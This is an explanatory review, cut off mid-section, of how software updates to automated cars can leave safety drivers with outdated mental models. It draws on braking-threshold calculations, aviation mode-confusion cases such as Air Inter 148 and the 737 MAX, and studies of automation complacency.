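# Mode confusion and unannounced behaviour changes in automated driving: why a safety driver may misjudge a software update

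## What a safety driver supervises and what an update can change

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of the driving within set conditions: steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to whatever else is on the road. Developers test these systems on public roads with a safety driver on board, a trained person who supervises the system and takes over when needed. Crash investigators also call this person an "operator". Much of the job is predicting what the system will do. After some weeks with the same software, a safety driver has a working picture of how it behaves, which psychologists call a mental model. It includes how far from a pedestrian the system brakes, when it yields, and at which junctions it tends to hand back control. The driver uses this model to tell normal behaviour from a fault.

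A software update can shift any of these points without changing how the cabin looks. The driver then supervises the new version with a mental model of the old one, and may wait for braking that no longer comes at the usual place or cancel braking that the engineers now intend. Automation research has long studied a related error called mode confusion, in which a person believes that the machine is in a different state from the one it is in. The concept developed around aircraft cockpits. After an update, the driver can know which state the car is in and still be wrong about what it does in that state.

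### Who has to act, level by level

The usual terms for dividing the work between person and machine come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its six levels differ in which parts of the driving the machine does and which are left to the person.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
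|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn, or brake for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road, supervises throughout, steps in at any moment |
| 3 | The whole driving task within set conditions, with a timely request when it needs a human | Need not supervise, but must respond to the request |
| 4 | The whole task within set conditions, including getting itself to a safe stop | Nothing; the person is a passenger |
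| 5 | The same, wherever a typical human driver could drive | Nothing |

An owner who supervises driver assistance is using a Level 2 system. SAE International (2021) states the duty to supervise in a one-page chart for lay readers: "You must constantly supervise these support features". Supervision is necessary because a Level 2 feature can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, and the owner has to handle everything else without being prompted.

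This table has no row for the safety driver. A level describes what the manufacturer intends the finished feature to do, and the standard explicitly rules out classifying a Level 4 feature as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. The safety driver must therefore watch constantly, as the owner of a Level 2 car must, in a car designed to work without help from anyone inside. A Level 3 car must issue a takeover request, a signal that the human has to take control, but a Level 4 design does not depend on one, so the safety driver cannot count on getting it. The standard also allows a Level 4 system to delay switching off when the driver asks, whereas a Level 2 feature disengages immediately.

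*AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, describes a safety driver's job as anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. Trainees go through classroom lessons and manual driving, then sit in the automated car on a closed course while actors perform scripted movements to which the car's response is already known. Instructors later introduce faults that require the trainee to step in. The scripted scenes familiarise drivers with the system's baseline behaviour, so drivers form a mental model of whichever software version the car was running that week. To account for this, the consortium wants managers to brief crews at least daily on updates since their last test, including new behaviours. SAE International then revised its own road-testing guidance,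 *J3018* (2020), to incorporate the consortium's material.

Owners get much less information. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) reports that drivers most often learn about assistance features from the owner's manual, which often does not specify which features the car has. It also notes that over-the-air updates, which deliver new software wirelessly, can change what a system does from one drive to the next.

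Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced the safety argument for road testing to three conditions: an alert driver, enough time to respond, and a disengagement that works. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise list first, among the requirements for a credible safety case, a supervisor who is alert and able to respond. An update that makes the car brake later reduces the time to respond, at least for a driver who waits to see what the car will do, even if the driver stays as alert and the disengagement still works.

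### Why software has thresholds and why engineers move them

Sensors provide a stream of estimates of where a person is, how fast they are moving, and where they will probably be in two seconds. The program has to convert these estimates into a yes-or-no command for emergency braking, and the value at which the command switches from no to yes is a threshold.

Many thresholds use time to collision. *Vision-based Pedestrian Alert Safety System (PASS) for Signalized Intersections* (2019) defines this for a car and a pedestrian as the time until they collide if both keep their present speed and direction. If the pedestrian is standing still in the car's path, the time to collision is the distance between them divided by the car's speed.

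A braking program can apply several thresholds in a row. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) describes a program that first predicts a spread of possible future positions for each pedestrian and calculates the fraction that overlap with the car's own future positions. If that fraction, the collision probability, exceeds 0.5, the program computes a risk score from the time to collision. If the score exceeds 0.99, the car makes an emergency stop. The braking limits in Uber's test cars in 2018 are the best-known example from the road.

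Thresholds can also be distances, and engineers can derive a minimum for them. *Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) calculates how far from a crossing a pedestrian should be when an approaching car gets an alert. The driver needs time to react and stop before the pedestrian reaches the crossing, so the minimum distance is the pedestrian's walking speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction and braking times. For a car at 60 km/h, a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking no harder than 5 m/s², the minimum is 6.13 m. The paper's simulations use 10 m as a precaution. The extra 3.87 m gives the driver more time but also triggers alerts for more people who are merely walking near a crossing.

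A 2019 study by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, summarised in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021), estimated that automatic brakes avoid a larger share of pedestrian collisions when they trigger at a longer time to collision, whether the braking is early and weak or late and hard. But a longer threshold also makes the car brake for more people who were never going to step out. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) varied the threshold in a collision-warning system and concluded that reliable detection means accepting many false positives, with more for pedestrians than between vehicles.

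Engineers can also reduce false stops by having the car wait briefly before it brakes. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, designed a backup braking channel for a research vehicle in Munich. Where their rule relies on timing, the car brakes only after the evidence persists over consecutive laser scans, so that one noisy reading does not stop it. The car keeps moving during these scans, so each extra scan slightly reduces the distance left for braking. If an object is already close and blocks enough of the path, the car brakes at once.

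Regulation also affects this trade-off. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns a standard that requires automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles. Carmakers objected that the standard would produce more false positives, as Boigon reported in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (2024). They have an interest in an easier test, but their claim points in the same direction as the result for collision warnings. Automatic emergency braking is outside the SAE levels because it acts only momentarily, but in a Level 4 car the same ability is part of the driving system and involves the same trade-off.

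There are good reasons to move a braking threshold in either direction. Developers might make the car brake earlier after a near miss, or later to reduce needless stops, which annoy passengers and can surprise the car behind. Better prediction can also justify later braking. According to *VLM-VPI* (2026), current systems cannot tell when a pedestrian has decided to let the car pass, so they brake even for nearby pedestrians who are already yielding. If an update fixes this, a safety driver who knows the old version will see the car hold its speed towards someone at the kerb. The car would do the same if it had failed to detect that person, so the driver may mistake the improvement for a fault.

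The braking point can move without anyone editing the threshold. In the two-step program above, if a new prediction model gives lower collision probabilities for the same pedestrian, the probability will cross 0.5 later and the car will brake later, even though neither limit has changed. The safety driver needs to be told where the car now brakes, but a developer who briefed crews only on changed settings would have nothing to report.

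### Wrong about the mode, or wrong about what the mode does

A mode is a system state that determines how the car behaves in a given situation and how duties are divided between the driver and the system. In an example of mode confusion from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, a driver brakes too late because they believe the function that keeps a safe distance to the car ahead is active when it is not. Displays can contribute to this kind of mistake. *How can humans understand their automated cars* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) describes the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, in which the steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the lane steering was switched on but not working properly. Without an accompanying sound, a driver who is watching the road, as a Level 2 driver should, would notice the change only by chance.

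An outdated mental model differs from mode confusion in that the safety driver knows which mode is active but is wrong about what the car will do in it. For example, suppose the display correctly shows that automated driving is active. Until last week, the software slowed for anyone standing at a crossing, but the current version slows only for people it predicts will step out. A driver who still has the old behaviour in mind will expect the car to slow for a man at the kerb, even when the software predicts that he will stay there.

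The two cases can look identical to an observer because both drivers react too late, but they need different remedies. A clearer symbol or a chime would help the driver who thinks distance-keeping is on. It would not help the safety driver at the crossing, who needs to learn what the new version does, through a briefing or practice, before encountering it in traffic.

Mode confusion and unannounced behaviour changes need separate names for anyone who has to prevent the error, because a driver can, at least in principle, check a mode on a display, but no display in the example distinguishes the old braking behaviour from the new. One could still define "brakes early" and "brakes late" as two modes and say that the safety driver is confused about the mode. Mode awareness in the full sense does cover both cases, since it means knowing which mode is active, what it does and what it leaves to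 the human.

An outdated mental model leads the driver to expect braking at the wrong moment. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the driver feels the car slow for no visible reason, assumes a false alarm and presses the accelerator. This is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the car was braking for a child the driver had not yet noticed. If the new version brakes later, the driver still expects the car to slow and waits a moment longer before intervening.

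Some owners have both habits even without an update. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes one participant who almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another who braked manually when the car approached a stop sign and did not slow as soon as expected. Each gave this as a reason for feeling safe. That reason holds as long as their expectations of when and how sharply the car brakes match its current software.

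Carsten and Martens also distinguish two kinds of automation surprise, the absence of an expected action and the presence of an unexpected one, and they regard only the second as a safety risk. Their examples of the second kind include a car that does not slow down as it approaches a traffic light. By the same reasoning, late braking belongs there too when the car holds its speed towards a pedestrian, although it sounds like the absence of an expected action.

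### An illustration: 40 km/h, before and after an update

In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) towards a person standing in its path. The old software version starts braking when the time to collision is 4 s, 44 m from the person. The new version starts braking at 2.5 s, or 28 m.

A driver who has to brake needs about 25.5 m to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the car covers 16.7 m before the brakes take effect. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 8.8 m (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). This is hard braking, and *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) uses the same figure as its maximum. The driver must therefore start to react at least 2.3 s before the collision. The table shows what happens if the car itself never brakes.

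| Driver starts to react at | Distance to the person | Time to spare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s (old trigger) | 44 m | 1.7 s | Stops 19 m short |
| 3.0 s | 33 m | 0.7 s | Stops 8 m short |
| 2.5 s (new trigger) | 28 m | 0.2 s | Stops 2 m short |
| 2.0 s | 22 m | None, 0.3 s too late | Hits the person at about 24 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 17 m | None, 0.8 s too late | Hits the person at 40 km/h |

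When the new version works, braking at 2.5 s is a defensible design, because software doesn't have a driver's 1.5 s reaction time and a steady deceleration of about 2.2 m/s² is enough to stop the car from 28 m. The problem arises when the software fails silently, meaning that it doesn't brake and gives no sign of the failure. Under the old version, if the car had not begun to slow by the 4 s point, the driver could tell that something was wrong with 1.7 s to spare. Under the new version, the driver can't tell from an absence of braking that anything is wrong until 2.5 s, which leaves only 0.2 s to spare.

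Suppose a driver with the old mental model is supervising the updated car. At 4 s the car does not brake. Taking over at once is safe, though unnecessary. But because the car has always braked at this point, the driver would naturally expect it to brake any moment and might wait. Waiting one second leaves 0.7 s to spare. If the driver waits two seconds and the software really has failed, the car hits the person at 24 km/h.

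These numbers depend on the assumptions, and some drivers will react faster. The review of obstacle avoidance cited above gives 0.7 s as a human's total time to sense a braking event and respond, which would leave a driver who waits for the new trigger 1.0 s to spare. Higher speeds reduce the spare time. With the same trigger times and a 1.5 s reaction, a driver who waits for the new trigger has practically no time to spare at 50 km/h and can no longer stop in time at 60 km/h.

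Telling the driver about the change solves only part of this problem. A driver who knows that the car now brakes at 2.5 s will not be surprised when it doesn't brake at 4 s, but one who waits until 2.5 s to see whether the software works still has a margin of only 0.2 s. Another half second of doubt leads to the same 24 km/h collision. To regain the old margin, the driver would have to take over at 4 s, which would prevent the later braking that the drive was meant to test.

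## What aviation learned about mode confusion, 1983 to 2019

### Bainbridge on the supervisor's job

A safety driver has to judge a machine that decides faster than a person can check it, a problem older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly for industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can enlarge the human's problems instead of removing them. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, which is usually checking that the automatic control works and taking over when it doesn't.

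Good automation makes it harder both to monitor a process and to take it over. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only watched for months is close to a beginner when taking over, probably after something has already gone wrong. Operators also need a feel for what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who has to take over immediately cannot do that. Vigilance experiments had also found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

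Bainbridge pointed out that to notice a fault, an operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which in complex operations takes special training or a special display. An update can put that training out of date. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one, because it makes them faster and from more information than a person can handle. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable overall.

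Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because an automatic controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She held that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The braking failure in the 40 km/h example develops well within a few seconds.

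### Mode errors and surprises in the cockpit

In the 1980s airliners acquired flight management systems, computers that fly a programmed route and can control height, speed and heading in many modes. The characteristic mistake with such systems is the mode error, which the textbook *Behind Human Error* defines in its chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one configuration of the device while the device is in another. By this definition, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on its mode.

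In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of studies for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them. An earlier survey had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the type were still being surprised, and Sarter and Woods wanted to know what the surprises were.

Twenty-eight of the pilots' accounts concerned mode changes that nobody in the cockpit had commanded. In the most common type, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent. If that rate pushed the airspeed too far from its target, the autopilot switched to another mode to protect the aircraft, and the vertical speed could then change dramatically. Pilots found such changes hard to follow on the displays.

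Other accounts describe the second kind of error, in which the person knows which mode is on but expects the wrong behaviour from it. One crew correctly believed that the autopilot, automatic throttle and vertical navigation mode were all on. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun its descent, it stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Air traffic control had earlier held it at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not corrected the cruise altitude in the computer.

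The survey also found an early example of the update problem. At the time, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots sent in 54 reports of the computer rejecting their entries, nearly twice the number about uncommanded mode changes. Most often, the pilot was trying to enter a height limit for the approach, which needed a different format in each version. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not include the correct format. These rejections often happened under time pressure and sometimes contributed to the aircraft deviating from its assigned altitude. Sarter and Woods concluded that airlines should consider such effects when managing software changes.

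Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and those who had run into problems were probably more likely to do so. The replies are therefore useful as a list of difficulties but a poor guide to how often each occurs. The two researchers also watched ten crews train for the aircraft and saw the same kinds of trouble. Crews learned the standard procedures quickly, but new or complicated tasks exposed gaps in their understanding. A pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle does on a normal take-off could struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

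In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a later summary of their research, Woods and Sarter (1998) named three conditions that together make surprises most likely: automation that acts without an instruction just beforehand, gaps in the user's mental model, and weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next. They also found that crews seldom discovered their mistake from a display. Crews usually noticed it when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the height at which it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. A safety driver is in the same position, with even less time to recover, if the first sign that an update has made the car brake later is that it fails to slow when expected.

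In 1996 a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, found that pilots frequently did not know which mode their equipment was in. The journalist Learmount traced the FAA's decision to investigate to a fatal 1994 accident at Nagoya, in which a pilot tried to overpower the autopilot. Ten years after the study, the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) wrote that incident reports still showed crews having difficulty with the automation and that training still varied.

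### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation had good records of what the aircraft did and set them out in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The crew had planned to approach a different runway, but changed their plan late to avoid a delay and accepted radar guidance from the controller. The guidance left them to one side of the approach track with a lot to do at once. They began the descent at the right place. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320.

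The published approach called for a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. It crashed about 45 seconds after the descent began, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. The crash site was at 2,620 feet, at a point where the aircraft should have been at about 4,300 feet, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* by RVS, a German research group.

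An A320 pilot could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and small display window for both. A push-button switched between the two modes. In angle mode, "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, the slope of this approach and the figure the captain had given in his briefing. In vertical speed mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. A pilot who meant to set the angle but had not switched modes would have produced the same descent that the flight recorder showed.

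Although the match is striking, the Commission of Investigation could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It judged two explanations "quite probable": a misunderstanding about the mode or a mistake in setting the value. Eight months after the crash, a control unit of the same type was found to have passed the autopilot a corrupted value, but the Commission judged a control unit fault on the accident flight "very improbable". Later accounts often state the cause with more certainty than the inquiry did. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, for instance, presents the mode error as fact.

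Investigators were more certain about why nobody corrected the descent. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the approach track and had left the vertical path to the automation. They were skipping many of the cross-checks their manual required and had hardly spoken to each other. The airline had not fitted the A320 with a ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not require at the time.

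Afterwards the window showed vertical speed with four digits, so that "-3300" could no longer be mistaken for an angle. This is the right sort of remedy for mode confusion, because a pilot can now recognise the wrong mode from the number itself. The Commission of Investigation also criticised the small text labels that showed crews of all new airliners which mode was on, because pilots had to look straight at them and decode them. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021), a review of 103 publications, found that text is still the usual way to show the mode in aircraft and cars.

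### Rushby's two machines

If a surprise is a disagreement between a system and a person's mental model of it, a computer can search for that disagreement before anyone flies. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how, using a case from a NASA study of crews in flight simulators. The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture, meant to stop the climb there. Shortly before they reached it, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. The captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm", but the function had armed and then disarmed itself.

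Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, first modelled the autopilot as a state machine, a list of possible states and the events that lead from one to another. He needed only two variables. One is the pitch mode, which has four possible values and determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its height. The other records whether altitude capture is armed. If capture is armed when the aircraft nears the chosen altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode and disarms capture, which is no longer needed.

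The pilot's mental model is a second, simpler state machine with one variable, which records whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. Pressing the altitude button sets the variable to yes, and it stays at yes until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot presses the button again. Getting close to the altitude does not change it.

Next comes a rule for when the two machines agree. The pilot's variable should be "yes" exactly when the autopilot either has capture armed or is already levelling off. A program called Murφ then runs both machines together and tries the possible events in every order until it reaches a state that breaks the rule, or has visited all the states there are. It needed 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

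| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses the altitude button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, the aircraft will keep climbing, but the pilot believes it will stop. The only sign in the cockpit is that a small window has changed from "ALT" to blank.

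Rushby's repair of the autopilot is more relevant to software updates. Two other researchers had proposed leaving capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and enters altitude hold. Rushby made that change in the autopilot's machine, left the pilot's machine alone and ran the search again. The change removed the original surprise but introduced a new one. If the pilot armed capture and then pressed altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture. The old autopilot would have left it armed, and the pilot still expected that. A safety improvement had made the pilot wrong about a case they had previously understood, though they had not forgotten or misread anything. It took two more rounds of changes before the program reported that the machines agreed in all seven states they could reach.

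A software update to a car likewise changes one of the two machines. In the earlier example, the old version brakes at a time to collision of 4 s and the new one at 2.5 s. These thresholds divide the approach into three bands: more than 4 s, between 4 and 2.5 s, and less than 2.5 s. The old software brakes in the two nearer bands and the new software only in the nearest. The driver's model still matches the old software, so it disagrees with the new software in the middle band, and a search would find this almost at once.

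However, the program would find the problem only if the analyst had included the braking in the model. To look for mode confusion, Rushby advised modelling the changes between modes and leaving out the details of behaviour within them, which keeps the search small. In a model built that way, the car in the example is in "automated driving" both before and after the update, the driver believes it is in that mode, and the program reports no error. Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. In that model, an indicator light solves the problem if the pilot looks at it before every action, but a mode light cannot correct an outdated mental model.

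The method's inventor acknowledged its limits. An analyst cannot observe a pilot's actual mental model, so the analyst writes down a plausible one, for example from the training material. The search also does not account for attention or for whether the pilot recalls the right model in time. Researchers have since tried to add some of these factors. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulation, and Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, included fatigue and reaction time in a model of drivers in a convoy. Cars present a further obstacle because a braking decision that depends on a trained prediction model, unlike an autopilot's mode logic, may have no written rule to copy into the first machine.

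### The 737 MAX: a change that crews were not told about

Boeing's 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s, entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward. At steep nose-up angles they produced extra lift, which made it too easy to pull the nose up further. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and no display showed when it was acting.

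Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It acted only when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-load were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees. Test flights in 2016 revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, where the g-load stays normal. Boeing dropped the g-load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed for the same effect. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set MCAS off. If the pilot moved the stabiliser back with the electric trim switch, MCAS waited five seconds, then activated again if the sensor reading was still high.

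Few people outside the project learned how far the change went. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked far outside normal flight and crews would never notice it. The FAA agreed. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they had not known its extent. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

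On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it with nose-up trim more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who used less trim. The aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and completed the flight.

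Boeing argued that it did not need to tell pilots about MCAS because a failure, whatever its cause, would look like a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. The company's safety assessment assumed that they would react within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board challenged this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a bad sensor. The accident crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude at the same time. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged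 the result catastrophic.

Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, including missing information about MCAS in manuals and training, reliance on a single sensor, faults in maintenance and the crew's coordination. An international panel of regulators found the same year that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

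These pilots knew that they were flying by hand with the flaps up, so they were not confused about the mode by the standard definition. Their mental model of hand flying came from the previous 737, in which pulling back on the control column stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled that cut-out for MCAS because it would have prevented the software from working as intended. The pilots' habit of pulling back therefore failed on the new variant, and nothing in the cockpit or the manual gave them a reason to expect this.

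Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX still crashed on 10 March 2019 after another bad sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had been told about the system but had never practised the failure in a simulator.

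### Differences training and why it missed MCAS

Aviation has a procedure for just this situation. When a manufacturer brings out a variant of an existing aircraft, an FAA board compares the two and decides how much extra training a pilot of the old one needs. This is differences training, and the FAA grades it in five levels:

| Level | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| A | Reads a bulletin or revised manual pages |
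| B | Takes a taught or computer-based course |
| C | Practises with the changed system on a training device |
| D | Practises manoeuvres on a more capable device |
| E | Trains in a full flight simulator or in the aircraft |

In 2017 the board chose level B training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. They could qualify with a computer course of about two hours, and the board's report did not mention MCAS.

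The grading procedure worked as designed, but the board applied it to an earlier version of the aircraft, in which MCAS acted only in extreme high-speed turns. The officials responsible for keeping pilots' mental models current had an outdated model themselves. Boeing also had strong reasons to keep the training level low. According to the House committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. The industry had long faced such pressure. Woods and Sarter had found in the 1990s that competition pushed airlines to shorten training, and that when teaching methods improved, managers used the gains to save time.

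Rushby had proposed checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft against the behaviour of another, such as an A320 model against an A340, and building the conversion course around the disagreements. This might have served as a cross-check. Checking a model of the older 737 against the MAX as delivered should have revealed MCAS quickly, if the events included a failed sensor. If the check had used the 2015 description of MCAS instead, it would have been as misleading as the board's comparison.

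When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event, with a force that pilots could overcome using the control column alone.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

A pilot who moves to a new variant holds a licence for that family of aircraft, returns to the simulator regularly and works beside a second pilot whose duties include catching mistakes. Safety drivers get some of this if their company follows the industry guidance on training and briefings. Private car owners get none of it, and no board decides what level of training an update requires.

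The time available to react differs even more. The Lion Air crew fought MCAS for most of an eleven-minute flight, and the pilots of Air Inter 148 had about 45 seconds in which a glance at the vertical speed would have saved them. The safety driver in the example had less than two seconds to spare even before the update. Cockpit procedures such as reading a checklist or asking a colleague take too long to help in that time. However, a driver can usually brake to a stop, whereas pilots must keep the aircraft flying while they work out what is wrong.

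Variants of an airliner appear years apart, so a board has time to compare them and airlines have time to write a training course. The software in a test fleet can change within a week, and convening experts to review every version would leave a company no time to drive. Grading could still work if it were largely automatic. A measure of how differently the new version drives could determine whether crews need a note, a briefing or a session on a closed track. Even then, the measure would have to come from the version actually in the cars.

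## Experiments on supervising automation and taking back control, from 1993

Differences training assumes that people who know how a machine behaves will supervise it accordingly. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later in cars on closed tracks. In one car experiment, after half an hour of smooth driving, some drivers relied on the car to do something their instructors had told them it could not do.

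### Steady automation and complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. Each person flew four 30-minute sessions. For some, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

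After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the varying one. The researchers called this complacency, meaning that operators check steady automation less than they should. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the type of routine made no difference.

Participants in this experiment therefore became complacent only when they had something else to do. A safety driver who only watches the road and the car is closer to the single-task case. Investigators found that the operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had been distracted by a phone, which is closer to the multi-task case.

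Frequent updates may not keep supervisors alert in the way that variation did in the experiment. The experiment varied how often the routine failed, and participants had regular chances to notice this. A driver sees no such evidence of a new braking threshold until someone is in the road.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it. This finding matters for safety drivers because most of the driving experiments below used ordinary drivers.

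### Reacting to the gap between prediction and sight

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation of how expectations delay a driver's response. It applies a theory from neuroscience to driving. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will pick up, and people react to the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what arrives.

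Suppose a driver following another car at a constant distance expects its image to stay the same size. If the car ahead brakes, its image grows, which researchers call looming, and this creates a prediction error. The driver can remove the error by accepting that the gap is closing, by braking until the image stops growing, or by a mixture of the two.

People make such predictions at several levels, and a change at a higher level can remove a surprise at a lower one. In an example from the same paper, a driver goes straight on from a lane reserved for right turns and hears other drivers honking. The honking makes no sense until the driver realises that the lane is only for turning right. Someone supervising automation can remove a surprise in a more dangerous way. If the car holds its speed towards a pedestrian, a driver with an outdated mental model can believe that it is about to brake.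 That belief explains everything the driver sees, so no action seems necessary.

On this theory, drivers who expect the car to brake should tolerate more looming before they brake themselves. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) found this with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead. In their experiment, summarised in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the system failed silently when the car ahead braked. Its users took longer to brake than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. Both groups faced the same kind of scene, but only the adaptive cruise control users had reason to expect the car to brake.

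Engström and colleagues present their paper as a first attempt to apply the theory to driving research. The theory is flexible enough to fit many results after the fact, so the evidence for expectation effects has to come mainly from experiments.

### The Volvo test-track study

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested these effects with a real car and a physical obstacle. The researchers worked for Volvo Cars and drew all 106 participants from its employees, excluding test drivers and anyone whose job involved developing automated driving.

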